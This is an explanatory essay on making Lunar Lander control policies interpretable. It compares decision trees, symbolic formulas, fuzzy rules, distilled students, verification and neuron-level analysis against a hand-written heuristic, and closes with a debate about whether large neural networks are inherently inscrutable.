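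Adding leaves helped less. With two variables per formula, going from 2 leaves to 32 raised the return only slightly. A designer who has room for a few more numbers should probably put them in the formulas.

Using more variables per formula makes the tree harder to read. An eight-leaf tree has seven thresholds and 16 formulas, which comes to 39 numbers with one variable per formula and 151 with all eight. The heuristic has eleven constants. The tree that matched the large network is small for a learned policy, but few people would find its 151 numbers easy to understand. Paleja, Niu and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between sparsity, depth and interpretability is unclear, which makes it hard to choose either setting.

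The same researchers also trained trees to drive in a simulation of a Michigan highway, where return was a poor guide to safety. Over ten test drives, the average returns of five trees ranged from 859 to 911, while their totals of unsafe lane changes ranged from 0 to 30. The tree with 30 had four leaves and one variable per formula. Allowing a second variable per formula reduced the total to zero. The one-variable tree with two leaves had 14, so adding leaves alone didn't reliably make driving safer.

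### Reading one leaf of the published tree

The lander tree printed by Paleja and colleagues has one variable per formula. In the leaf quoted earlier, the main engine command is 2.1 × angle + 0.2 and the side engine command is 9.8 × angle − 0.5. The heuristic's main-engine rule is quite different. Its continuous version uses

main engine command = 5.5 × size of s[0] − 10 s[1] − 10 s[3] − 1

which gives more thrust when the lander falls faster or gets lower, and doesn't involve the angle.

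The path to the leaf explains part of the difference. The tree uses this leaf when the left leg is off the ground, s[2] is above −0.07 and s[5] is above zero. The paper gives the s[2] threshold as −0.07 metres a second, but the state's scaling makes it −0.35 units a second. So the lander is turning left while moving either right or very slowly left.

The side-engine formula makes sense in that situation. The left engine fires when the lander leans right at all, the right engine fires when it leans left by more than 0.10 radians, and neither fires in between. The leaf therefore steers the lander toward a slight left lean, the correct direction for braking a rightward drift. The heuristic sets a larger lean for a faster drift, while this leaf uses the same narrow range at any speed.

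The main-engine formula also has a partial physical justification. The engine is off when the lander leans right by more than 0.095 radians, where its thrust would add to the drift. It gets stronger as the lander leans left, where its thrust opposes the drift. When the lander is upright, the command of 0.2 means 60% power. Full thrust is 1.7 times the lander's weight, so 60% power gives 1.02 times its weight. The constant is close to the command that holds the lander's vertical speed steady, although no one chose it for that reason.

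The path and the formulas don't explain how the lander brakes its fall. The state worked by hand earlier would reach this leaf if the lander were turning left very slowly. In that state the lander leans left by 0.05 radians, and the leaf sets the main engine to 65% power whether the lander is falling at 6 units a second or 3. The heuristic uses full power in the first case and none in the second. At 65% power, the lander would need about 16 units of height to stop a fall of 6 units a second, but it starts only 9.4 units up.

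Most of the braking must therefore happen in other leaves. The controller switches to another leaf as soon as the lander stops turning left, which could happen several times a second, so the lander's average thrust may depend on how it alternates between leaves. A reader can't work that out from one leaf, but a flight log that records the leaf, the power and the falling speed at each step would show it. Replacing this leaf's main-engine formula with the heuristic's and flying the same seeds would show whether the missing speed term matters.

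Trees of this type averaged just under 200 points, so the missing term may well be a weakness. Limiting each formula to one variable made the leaf shorter and, by the usual measures, more interpretable, but it also removed the variable that would have made the main-engine rule easy to justify.

### Searching for formulas

Symbolic policy search looks for an algebraic formula for each engine, choosing its variables, operations and constants. *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021) introduced deep symbolic policy (DSP), in which a neural network generates a formula one symbol at a time. The formula then controls the lander in simulation, and the return serves as the network's reward. The formula needs no gradient because the network only has to learn which symbols tend to lead to good formulas. The drawback is that a full set of flights yields only one reward.

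*Efficient Symbolic Policy Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Expression* (2023), by Guo, Zhang and colleagues, replaced this with ESPL, a method that uses gradients throughout. It starts from a network whose units are operations such as multiplication, division, sine and logarithm, so the network is one large formula. Each connection has a probability of being kept. At each training step, the program draws a random on-or-off mask from these probabilities and uses the straight-through trick to pass gradients back to them. A penalty gradually pushes the probabilities down until only a short formula remains. ESPL also adds noise to its choices, which had hurt the trees, but it smooths those choices less as training proceeds.

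| Method | Training episodes | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| ESPL formula | 1,000 | 283.56 |
| DSP formula | 400,000 | 261.36 |
| SAC network | – | 276.92 |
| Formula fitted to a trained network | 1,000 | 56.08 |

Each return is an average over 1,000 flights. The ESPL and SAC figures are for the best of three training runs, while the trees' figures average all five runs, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. DSP's formulas were shorter than ESPL's, averaging 6.5 symbols per engine against 16.5, but DSP needed an already trained network for tasks with more than one command, while ESPL started from scratch.

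*S-REINFORCE* (2023) trains networks on the continuous lander with an ordinary gradient method and fits formulas to their outputs during training.

### A lander formula compared with the heuristic

In the heuristic's notation, ESPL's main-engine formula is

main = (0.14 − 2.57 s[3]) × (0.48 − 0.68 log(0.5 s[1])) − 1.44

The formula uses only height and vertical velocity. The engine starts when the result passes zero, so the formula limits the descent speed, as the heuristic does.

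| Height above the pad (units) | Heuristic's limit (units a second) | ESPL formula's limit (units a second) |
|---|---|---|
| 9.4 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The learned policy comes down more slowly at every height, and by this calculation its descent takes about a second longer. Under the formula, whenever the main engine fires, it would also fire if the lander were falling faster, a property that the language model's version of the heuristic lost.

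The formula has no counterpart to the heuristic's V-shaped target height, so a motionless lander far from the pad sinks regardless of the terrain below. The slower descent gives the lander more time to reach the centre, which may be why the formula still scores well.

The side-engine formula is much harder to read:

side = −5.72 s[2] + 4.42 sin(2.54 s[4] + 0.03) − 0.4 + (6.5 s[5] + 2.13 cos(0.78 sin(4.15 s[0] − 0.05) + 1.98) + 0.98) / (4.71 s[6] + 0.77)

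Guo, Zhang and colleagues explain that it adjusts the engines according to lean and horizontal motion, and call one part of it highly nonlinear. Near the centre, with the lander almost upright and in the air, the sines and the cosine are nearly straight lines, and the separate constants almost cancel. What remains looks like the heuristic's formula within its lean limit:

- ESPL: side ≈ −8.3 s[0] − 5.7 s[2] + 11.2 s[4] + 8.4 s[5]
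- Heuristic: side = −5 s[0] − 10 s[2] + 10 s[4] + 20 s[5]

The learned formula and the heuristic use the same four variables with the same signs. The learned formula is approximately a pair of nested PD controllers, although nobody built that structure into the search. It steers by the lander's predicted position 1.4 seconds ahead, compared with 4 seconds for the heuristic, and predicts the lander's turning 0.3 seconds ahead, compared with 0.8. Under the earlier simplified equation for sideways motion, the lander would overshoot the centre by about 10% with the learned formula.

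Taking the sine of the position also limits the target lean from the position term to about 0.14 radians to the left or 0.18 to the right, much as the heuristic caps its target angle at 0.4.

However, a sine reverses direction once its input is large enough, while a cap stays at its limit. In the state (0.9, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), the lander is upright and motionless, 9 units right of the centre and 1 unit from the edge of the screen. The formula gives a side command of about +1, which fires the right engine and tips the lander away from the pad, whereas the heuristic fires the left engine. The formula's angle term also reverses, so past a lean of about 70 degrees it pushes the lander further over. Ordinary flights should almost never reach either state, so the formula could average 283 points over 1,000 flights despite these faults.

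The printed formula is also incomplete as a program, because its logarithm is undefined at or below pad level, where the lander ends its flight. During training, ESPL replaces very small inputs with a fixed minimum, and anyone copying the formula needs that minimum too.

Contact with the left leg divides the position and turning terms by about seven, which resembles the heuristic's override after touchdown. The right leg doesn't appear, and the path through the published tree also checks only the left leg. On a level pad the two legs usually touch down at almost the same time, so one is a good substitute for the other, just as the opponent's position was a good substitute for the ball's in the Pong program. The difference between the legs could matter on a slope.

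Guo, Zhang and colleagues also trained networks that generate a new formula when the physics changes. On cart-pole, where a controller moves a cart to balance a pole hinged to it, the result was always close to

push = c1 × angle + c2 × turning speed

The two gains tended to rise when the researchers made the cart's force weaker or the pole longer, as an engineer would expect. Such a controller could adapt to a change in gravity, unlike the heuristic, whose constants are fixed. A person can read each formula but not the network that chooses its gains.

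### Fuzzy rules and genetic programming

Some methods need no gradients because they only compare complete policies. Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020) tested several of them on cart-pole in *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*. They learned a model of cart-pole from 10,000 recorded steps and scored each candidate policy on that model instead of the benchmark itself.

A fuzzy rule has the form "if the state is near this point, push this hard". Each rule has a centre and a width for every variable, and its influence fades smoothly as the state moves away from the centre. The push is a weighted average of all the rules:

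push = tanh(α × sum of (influence × rule's push) / sum of influences)

A particle swarm sets the numbers in the rules by keeping many candidate settings and moving each one towards the best that it and its neighbours have found. Two rules were enough to balance the pole. But every rule includes every variable, so each rule for the lander would need eight centres and eight widths in addition to its action. Hein and colleagues warn that such rules become unreadable on systems with many variables.

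Genetic programming also chooses which variables to include. It stores each policy as a tree of operations, selects the better ones and swaps branches between them to make new policies. It returns the best policy at each level of complexity, so the designer can see how much performance a longer formula would gain. One short result was

push = 6.98 × angle + 2 × turning speed + position + 0.94 × velocity

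By calculation, the linear-quadratic regulator gave

push = 38.8 × angle + 10.1 × turning speed + 2.8 × position + 3.9 × velocity

The ratio of the first two gains is about 3.5 in the evolved formula and 3.8 in the calculated one. On the four-variable benchmark, where lower penalties are better, the evolved formula scored 2.73 and the calculated one 3.01. A two-rule fuzzy controller scored 2.72. Neural networks tuned by a particle swarm averaged 2.83, so the evolved formula and the fuzzy controller did at least as well as the networks.

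The method also worked on a real cart-pole with cheap, noisy sensors. A person drove the cart with a game pad to produce about 17,000 steps of data, and the researchers balanced the pole with the first formula they tried. That formula divides by 0.65 plus a past turning speed, so its output becomes enormous when that speed is close to −0.65. A reader can spot this risk at once and add a limit, which would be much harder with a network.

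Rules with sharp boundaries have done less well on the lander. *Deep Inductive Logic Programming meets Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a policy of logical rules learned from a state in which each of the six continuous variables is reduced to three values. The policy landed from some starting states, often with returns over 200, but the results depended heavily on where the researchers set the boundaries between values. With only three levels of falling speed, a rule can't adjust the speed limit smoothly as the lander descends.

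### The methods in 2025 and 2026

Most of the lander results above date from 2021 to 2023. More recently, *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) shortens trees fitted to a trained network. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) addresses earlier tree methods' need for structured inputs or hand-designed features. The lander meets that need by supplying eight named measurements, which a camera image would not provide.

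The closest alternative to direct training is now to have a language model write the policy. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) calls this a more recent version of the same broad idea as DSP. It makes a coding agent and an exhaustive program search use the same restricted language, which separates the effect of the search method from the effect of the policy's form. The best lander controllers that coding agents wrote in November 2026 scored in the same range as ESPL's formula and the three-variable trees, so direct training is still competitive on score. It produces no comments that could be false, but readers have to work out for themselves why the policy works.

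### Starting from a person's rules

A warm start begins training from rules written by a person. The soft question used in trees can represent such a rule almost exactly. For example, to test whether the lander is right of the centre, the programmer sets the weight of s[0] to 1, sets all other weights and the offset to 0, and makes the curve steep. Gradient-based training can then adjust the rule.

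Most of the heuristic's continuous version fits into a tree with four leaves:

```
if the left leg or the right leg touches the ground:
    main = -10*s[3] - 1
    side = 0
otherwise, if s[0] > 0:
    main =  5.5*s[0] - 10*s[1] - 10*s[3] - 1
    side = -5*s[0] - 10*s[2] + 10*s[4] + 20*s[5]
otherwise:
    main = -5.5*s[0] - 10*s[1] - 10*s[3] - 1
    side = -5*s[0] - 10*s[2] + 10*s[4] + 20*s[5]
```

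Each leg needs its own question, so the first rule takes up two leaves. Only the limit on the target angle doesn't fit, because it depends on a combination of position and speed, and each question tests a single variable. That limit often applies, so the designer would need extra leaves to approximate it.

Paleja, Niu and colleagues describe a way to grow a tree from such a starting point, drawing on earlier work by Silva and Gombolay about encoding human knowledge. While the existing tree keeps flying, the program also trains a copy that is one level deeper and starts with the same upper questions and random lower ones. Where the copy's new leaves choose actions with clearly less randomness than the old leaf, they replace it. The original rules stay at the top of the tree, although training can still change their numbers.

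A good return doesn't show how much training changed the rules. In the 2019 study described earlier, warm-started policies tended to keep firing their side engines after landing. Training might have weakened a sound rule, or the rules might never have covered that case. Comparing the weights before and after training would show which happened. In a tree with hard choices, a reader can count how many questions now test a different variable, then convert the remaining numbers into speed limits and prediction times.

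The language-model search that started from the heuristic is one measured example, though it didn't use gradients. It kept the heuristic's layout but halved the sideways prediction time and cut the turning prediction time to 0.3 seconds. ESPL started with no human rules, but its formula also has a turning prediction time of 0.3 seconds and uses the same steering variables as the heuristic. A trained policy that still resembles the original rules might therefore have reached them from a random start too. Finding out how much the human rules contributed would require training the same tree from the heuristic and from a random start, then comparing the results.

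## Extracting a readable account from a trained network

Many controllers are already trained neural networks, so engineers can no longer choose a readable form before training. They can distil such a network into a simpler policy and read that, or study the network's own parts. Distillation produces a program that people can follow and edit, but the program may behave differently from the network. Studying the network directly avoids that problem, but so far researchers have explained only a few parts at a time this way.

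### Inside a lander network

The lander network described earlier, with 4,996 weights and offsets, has two hidden layers of 64 units, called neurons. With the widely used ReLU function, each neuron in the first layer computes

activity = max(0, w1 s[0] + w2 s[1] + … + w8 s[7] + offset)

Each neuron in the second layer does the same with the 64 outputs of the first, and four final sums score the actions. PPO also trains a second network to estimate the return from each state, which brings the total to about 9,800 parameters if its hidden layers are the same size. A DQN policy with three hidden layers of 64 neurons has about 9,200.

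No single weight has a meaning of its own. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and offset and halving its outgoing weights leaves all the actions the same. So does swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections. Two networks can therefore fly identically although almost all their numbers differ. A weight's effect also depends on the state, because a neuron with a negative sum outputs zero, and its outgoing weights then have no effect.

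Each neuron is either on or off, and once a reader knows which neurons are on, the rest is a plain weighted sum. *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (2024) gives an example with two inputs and two hidden neurons, where the final sum is −2x1 − x2 when only the first neuron is on. A tree that tests each neuron in turn reproduces the network exactly, but one hidden layer of d neurons gives a tree with 2^(d+1) − 1 nodes. That is 7 nodes for two neurons and about 37 billion billion for 64, so a readable account of a lander network has to leave something out.

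### Distillation with VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which distils a network into a decision tree. It builds on Q-DAgger, the weighted form of imitation described earlier. The network is the teacher and the tree is the student:

1. The teacher plays several episodes, and the program records each state and the teacher's action.
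2. The program gives each state a weight and draws a training set in which heavily weighted states appear more often.
3. A standard algorithm fits a tree to this set.
4. The tree plays the next episodes. The program records the states that the tree reaches, but labels them with the actions the teacher would have chosen.
5. The program adds these states to the earlier data and returns to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, it keeps the tree that performed best in testing.

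The weight of a state is

weight = V(state) − lowest Q(state, action)

V is the teacher's expected return from that state. Q is the expected return if the controller takes a given action first and then follows the teacher. The weight is therefore the expected return lost by taking the worst action. Suppose that high above the pad, the four actions lead to expected returns of 230, 229, 229 and 228, so the weight is 2. Just above the ground in a fast fall, the main engine might lead to 230 and the other actions to 30, for a weight of 200. The second state would then appear 100 times as often in the training set. For teachers without Q values, VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the probability that the teacher gives each action.

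Bastani and colleagues use a small task to show why agreement with the teacher is a poor target for training a student. The teacher walks left along a corridor and turns off just before the end to collect a large reward. A student that always goes left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the turn, but earns no reward. If the student always goes right instead, it disagrees almost everywhere but collects a nearly equal reward at the other end.

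On the Atari game Pong, VIPER's tree reached the maximum score with 769 nodes, while unweighted DAgger needed 7,967. In a 2024 study by Kohler and colleagues, however, trees of the same size played Pong about equally well with either method. They suggest that the teacher's value estimates or their use of a different type of tree may explain the different result. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance of size and performance.

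A tree of 769 nodes is too large for most people to read as a whole. Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with only one question to balance a pole on a cart, but one with 9,757 nodes for a simulated running robot. Distillation also depends on how well a tree can copy the particular teacher. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that if the copy is poor, the policy performs poorly, even though a different tree might have done the task well.

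### Programs that people can edit

Kohler and colleagues' method is designed to produce smaller trees, which it prints as Python. It ignores measurements that never change, limits the number of leaves and merges redundant branches. A test in the tree can compare a threshold with either a single measurement or the difference between two, such as the player's height minus the ball's. On the Atari games, no tree limited to single measurements came close to the teacher. With differences allowed, 64-node programs matched or beat the teacher on most of the games, but not on Tennis. They also failed to control two simulated robots that hop and walk. Extracting one 32-node program for each side of the net and joining them improved the Tennis result.

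The edits to Pong and Seaquest described earlier used programs of this kind. The same study also distilled a rule written by a person, so the extracted program can be compared with the original intention. The rule was a fertiliser schedule for maize, with doses of 27, 35 and 54 units at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The extracted program gave the same doses.

However, the program contains no such schedule. One of its tests checks whether nitrogen minus biomass is below −930.64, and another subtracts the number of days since planting from the nitrogen figure. Kohler and colleagues present the program as an interpretation of the expert's rule, and an agricultural specialist confirmed that its variables are sensible. But a reader would not learn from it that the expert was following a calendar. The lander heuristic would suit the same experiment, because comparing the extracted tree with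 the heuristic's source code would show whether the tree had recovered anything like a target angle.

### Matching actions without landing

In *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020) distilled a lander network with 4,996 parameters into decision trees. Each question in a tree is a formula that adds up products and powers of the state variables. They trained the trees on 10,000 of the network's decisions, using two kinds of training set. The regular set kept the actions in their original proportions, and the balanced set contained each action about equally often.

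| Training set | Maximum depth | Average number of rules | Test actions matched | Landings completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 3 | 5.6 | 76% | 14% |
| Balanced | 3 | 4.4 | 67% | 42% |
| Regular | 6 | 34.7 | 82% | 48% |
| Balanced | 6 | 25.7 | 72% | 93% |

The agreement figures are averages over ten trees, and the landing figures are for the median tree. At both depths, the trees that landed more often agreed with the network less often. This is probably because common actions dominate the regular set, so a tree can score well by copying routine steps. The balanced set gives more weight to rare actions, which may be the ones that prevent a crash. A tree with 76% agreement would differ from the network more than 30 times in a 140-step descent, and the percentage does not show whether any of those differences matter.

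The researchers then cut the median tree from the last row, which has 26 rules, down to its top few levels. They kept the form of each rule but adjusted the coefficients with a genetic algorithm, which scored each version by its average return over 20 flights. This is closed-loop optimisation, because the tree's actions determine the states it meets.

| Rules kept | Landings before | Landings after | Return before | Return after |
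|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 48% | −1,676 | −134 |
| 4 | 51% | 96% | 43 | 231 |
| 7 | 82% | 99% | 54 | 235 |
| 13 | 79% | 93% | 56 | 183 |
| 26 | 93% | 94% | 169 | 215 |

The original network landed 94% of the time, with a return of 247, so four rules were enough to land about as reliably.

Dhebar and colleagues print the rules from a second run before and after this adjustment. Before it, the four-rule tree usually hovered above the pad until time ran out. For a lander in the air, one of its rules tests whether

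0.17/vx − 0.64 vy + 0.90/h² + 0.29

is above zero. Here h is the height and vx and vy are the velocities, each rescaled to run from 1 to 2. The result is larger when the lander is lower or falling faster, so the rule resembles the heuristic's descent limit. The adjustment changed 0.64 to 0.78 and 0.29 to 0.35. By calculation, this raises the falling speed at which the rule switches by about 1 to 3 units a second, with the largest increase near the ground. If the main engine fires on the faster side, the change would help explain why the adjusted tree stopped hovering and landed. In another rule, a coefficient shrank from 0.16 to 0.0013, which practically removed its term.

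After these changes, the tree does not reliably describe the original network. The genetic algorithm rewarded landings rather than agreement with the network, so nothing kept the tree's choices close to the network's. The tree's success shows that four rules of this form can land the craft, but not that the network lands it the same way. Anyone using the adjusted tree to explain the network would have to measure their agreement again, especially in states where a wrong action has serious consequences.

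### Linear scores fitted to three lander networks

*ReShap* distils lander networks trained with PPO, DQN and A2C, another standard learning method. It records the states and actions from 1,000 episodes flown by each network, then fits simple student models to them. Unlike in VIPER, the students never fly during data collection. The table gives each student's return as a percentage of its network's return.

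| Student | PPO | A2C | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 81.8% | 55.0% | 45.6% |
| One linear score per action (logistic regression) | 99.1% | 44.9% | 198.4% |
| One formula for the action's number (linear regression) | −258.1% | −598.8% | −1,471.0% |

The last method fails because the action numbers are only labels. Left is 1, the main engine is 2 and right is 3, so a formula that averages left and right fires the main engine.

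The linear policy quoted in the previous section, with an unexpected sign on horizontal position, came from the A2C network. That student kept less than half of the network's return, so the odd sign is weak evidence about how the network flies. The PPO student kept nearly all of it and is a better one to compare with the heuristic. These are its weights, leaving out the leg contacts:

| Action | Constant | s[0] | s[1] | s[2] | s[3] | s[4] | s[5] |
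|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 3.5 | 6.7 | −3.3 | 37.1 | −4.1 | −3.5 |
| Left engine | 0.3 | 11.5 | 5.5 | 18.3 | 14.7 | −41.9 | −32.9 |
| Main engine | −3.4 | −4.6 | −11.5 | 5.9 | −61.9 | 3.9 | −7.8 |
| Right engine | 3.0 | −10.4 | −0.6 | −20.9 | 10.1 | 42.1 | 44.2 |

The main engine's largest weight is on vertical velocity, and the side engines' largest weights are on angle and angular velocity, as a reader of the heuristic would expect. The left and right rows are also close to mirror images for position, sideways velocity, angle and angular velocity, although the fitting method didn't require this.

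Adding the same number to all four scores changes nothing, so only the differences between rows matter. Subtracting the right engine's row from the left engine's gives a formula to compare with the heuristic's turning correction within its lean limit:

- PPO student: 21.9 s[0] + 39.2 s[2] − 84.0 s[4] − 77.1 s[5], plus smaller terms for height, falling speed and a constant
- Heuristic: 0.25 s[0] + 0.5 s[2] − 0.5 s[4] − 1.0 s[5]

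All four signs agree, and they agree for the DQN student too. The ratios convert to the same prediction times as before:

| Quantity (seconds) | Heuristic | PPO student | DQN student | A2C student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways prediction time | 4 | 3.6 | 2.2 | none, because the position sign is reversed |
| Turning prediction time | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The heuristic's target height is a V-shaped function of horizontal position, which a linear score can't express. The PPO student instead favours the main engine more on the left and less on the right. The network may have learned something like the V, but a linear student could not represent it.

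The PPO student also implies a limit on descent speed. For an upright lander above the pad with no sideways motion or rotation, the main engine has the highest score at falling speeds above 2.7 units a second at the starting height, 1.4 at 4 units up and 0.7 at the pad. The heuristic's limits are 11.3, 5.25 and 0.75. The two controllers would touch down at similar speeds, but the student would descend much more slowly. When the lander is falling more slowly than the limit, the student usually fires a side engine because it has no deadband. Two of the example states in *ReShap* have heights of about 3 and 4 units and falling speeds of 1.3 and 1.5, which suggests that the network also descends slowly.

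The DQN results also show that a student can perform well without being faithful to the network. The linear student chose the network's action in 73.0% of states and earned almost twice its return. The tree agreed more often, in 78.0% of states, but earned less than half the network's return. *ReShap* therefore treats return as the main measure and agreement as a secondary one. That is sensible for choosing a replacement controller, but not for explaining the network, because a student that flies much better has failed to capture whatever makes the network fly badly.

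### Proofs about an extracted tree

Bastani and colleagues developed VIPER mainly to prove properties of the extracted trees. In a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, they distilled a network into a tree with 31 nodes, which played perfectly in tests. They used Z3 to check whether the paddle would always return the ball, and found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Adding one question at the top of the tree fixed this, as did making the paddle slightly longer. In each case, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses.

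The original network did not fail on that counterexample, although Bastani and colleagues say they can't know whether it had other faults. Distillation may therefore have introduced the error. The proof is useful if engineers install the repaired tree, but it doesn't cover the original network.

Proofs about decision trees are much faster than proofs about networks. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the measurements could change before the controller chose a different action. This took less than three seconds per state for the tree, while a specialised solver for a network took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and failed to finish the fifth within an hour. Proofs about whole episodes also need a model of the physics. On the cart-pole task, they used a linear approximation of the pole's motion to prove that it stays up for the first ten steps.

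Newer tools can analyse small networks directly. *PREMAP* (2024) approximates the set of inputs that lead to a chosen output, and one of its test cases is a lander network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. This avoids the differences between an extracted tree and the original network, but the range of inputs still has to be chosen carefully. The lander test covers states in which both legs are on the ground while the lander is up to 6.7 units high and falling at up to 15 units a second. Most of these combinations can't occur, because the hills near the pad rise only about 1.1 units above it.

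### Neurons, probes and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's parts produce its behaviour. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), the field assumes that an algorithm simpler than the full network can explain the behaviour, and that a small part of the network, called a circuit, carries out this algorithm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes circuits as graphs of components that affect one another. It also covers a 1990s approach in which researchers grouped the internal activity of networks with memory into a few states and described each network as a simple machine moving between them.

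Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied individual neurons in a DQN lander network with three layers of 64. They divided each continuous state variable into four ranges, placing the boundaries where the network's estimate of the return changed most. A search program then combined these ranges and the leg contacts with "and", "or" and "not" to find the formula that best predicted when each neuron was active. It scored each match by the Jaccard similarity:

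similarity = states where the neuron is active and the formula is true / states where at least one of these holds

Neuron 19 matched "both legs are on the ground" with a similarity of 0.984. The heuristic's override uses a similar test but needs only one leg on the ground. Neuron 9 matched a formula for the lower left of the screen with a similarity of 0.840.

The highest score, 0.999 for neuron 41, is the least informative. Jiang and colleagues interpret this neuron as a detector of high-energy states, but the long formula it matched is true for most landers in the air, including almost any whose right leg is off the ground and whose sideways speed is moderate. A formula that is always true would score 0.95 on a neuron active in 95% of states, so each score needs to be compared with what a trivial formula would achieve.

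Jiang and colleagues also tested what neuron 5 does. Its formula mainly describes the lander being to the right of the pad, and the neuron contributes more to the left engine's score than any other neuron does. In one state, the lander was 2.7 units right of the centre, the neuron was active and the left engine fired. When the researchers moved the lander to 2.4 units left of the centre, the neuron switched off and the main engine fired instead.

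This result fits the explanation but does not isolate the neuron's effect, because changing the lander's position can affect every neuron in the network. A stricter test would be to leave the lander where it was, set only neuron 5 to zero and check whether the left engine still fired. If it did, other neurons must be able to trigger the engine without neuron 5.

Jiang and colleagues tried networks of several sizes, all of which solved the task, and picked one whose neurons matched the formulas well. Wider networks earned similar rewards, but their neurons matched less well. The researchers attribute this to knowledge being spread over more neurons. The neurons of a typical lander network may therefore be harder to label.

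A probe is a small model trained to read some quantity from a network's internal activity. On the lander, a successful probe for position or speed would mean little, because the network receives those numbers as inputs. A probe for the time left until touchdown would be more interesting, but an untrained network might also preserve enough of the inputs for a probe to calculate it. *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (2021) reports that when policies received compact descriptions of images, a network with random weights had about as much structure in its hidden layers as a trained one. Networks that received the full images did not show this effect. The lander's eight inputs are also a compact description, so any probe or neuron label should also be tested on an untrained network.

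Researchers can also train a network to be easier to inspect. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) penalises connections according to their length, which encourages neurons with related functions to form groups. It then changes a group's parameters to test what the group does. A Pong network trained with the penalty kept strong connections to the opponent's position, the same mistaken reliance that Kohler and colleagues corrected in their Python program. In both cases, earlier work had already reported the flaw.

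## Judging whether readability can survive in larger systems

A lander network has about 5,000 weights and offsets, and researchers have explained only parts of one such network. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion. Reading one number a second, a person would need less than an hour and a half to finish the lander network and about 5,500 years to finish GPT-3.

People who work on AI safety often call such networks "giant inscrutable matrices", but they disagree about why the networks are so hard to read. Another method might produce readable systems if the cause is the way engineers build them. But if the networks are hard to read because their abilities require so much knowledge, any system with the same abilities would be about as hard to understand.

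### Construction or content

Some people blame the way AI systems are built for making them hard to read. Training starts with large blocks of random numbers and adjusts them little by little until the outputs improve. Nothing in this process favours a tidy layout, so on this view engineers should build AI from other components.

Defenders of neural networks argued the opposite in 2023. They said that all known generally intelligent systems, including brains, consist of huge numbers of simple connected units. Programmers spent decades writing specialised software to translate text and recognise images, and networks overtook it within a few years. Matrices are also easier to study than brains, because anyone with the file can read or change every weight. Above all, people write about almost everything, so any model that predicts human writing well has to represent an enormous range of subjects,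 which would be hard to read in any format. The defenders concluded that a much easier alternative probably doesn't exist, and that hoping for one distracts from studying the networks people use.

Lunar Lander clearly doesn't require an unreadable controller. The heuristic needs eleven constants, and the four rules that Dhebar and colleagues optimised landed 96% of the time. A network with 4,996 numbers is hard to read on this task only because its training did not favour a shorter solution.

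But the lander can't test the argument about content, because landing requires almost no knowledge, while predicting text is harder to do without facts. For example, the heuristic doesn't contain the strength of gravity, which appears only in the simulator.

### Separate parts and named parts

Critics of the 2023 argument replied that engineers could at least separate a system's world model, which predicts what will happen, from its values, which rate the outcomes. Both parts might be hard to read, but engineers would know where to look for the system's goals and might be able to replace them.

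The lander controller by Chen and colleagues has this kind of separation between a model of the craft's motion and a set of penalties. But training adjusted the model to raise the return, not to predict motion, so its numbers need not match the real physics. A component called a world model may therefore not describe the world unless it learns from its prediction errors.

Goals are also harder to separate in a larger system. The lander's target is the point (0, 0), so a developer can move it one unit to the right by subtracting 0.1 from s[0]. A goal such as protecting people has no coordinates and has to refer to the world model's representation of people. If that representation differs from what the designers mean by "people", a correctly written goal will still have the wrong target.

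Another reply was that networks are harder to read than their subject matter requires. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping their representations, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Results from the lander networks give some support to the general point, though not to superposition in particular. Neurons in Jiang and colleagues' wider networks were harder to label even though the task was the same, so the extra difficulty came from the networks.

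A more ambitious reply was a thought experiment about a chatbot that skilled programmers wrote entirely by hand. It would contain a chess engine, an algebra package, a rhyme checker and a long list of facts, all clearly named. Changing one entry to say that penguins live in Canada would put penguins into its poems about Canada. Nobody has built such a program with the abilities of a large language model, so the example shows only that one is conceivable.

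The usual objection is that a long enough program becomes unreadable even if every line is clear. The heuristic already has a mild form of this problem, since its landing speed depends on three constants in different parts of the function. Eleven constants form 55 pairs that might interact, while a million facts form about 500 billion. Good design would prevent most of these interactions, but a reader would still have to find the rest. Names and comments can also be wrong, as with the drift "correction" in Guo, Li and colleagues' evolved program.

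### Whether inscrutability was inevitable

In a 2025 discussion of the dispute, one question was whether an AI system's source code contains facts such as "tyres are usually black". If it does, programmers must also write in the exceptions, such as muddy tyres, and the code becomes enormous. If it doesn't, the code must define a learning algorithm. That algorithm can be short and clear, as GPT-3's was, but this doesn't make the resulting model readable. Likewise, the PPO algorithm is readable, but the weights it produces for the lander are not.

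Replacing a large model's matrices with another format would not by itself make the model readable, because a cause-and-effect diagram with 175 billion unlabelled arrows would be just as hard to follow. A model with far fewer parameters would be easier to read, but it might not hold enough information. An adult knows about 20,000 words, so a model with 175,000 parameters would have fewer than nine for each word.

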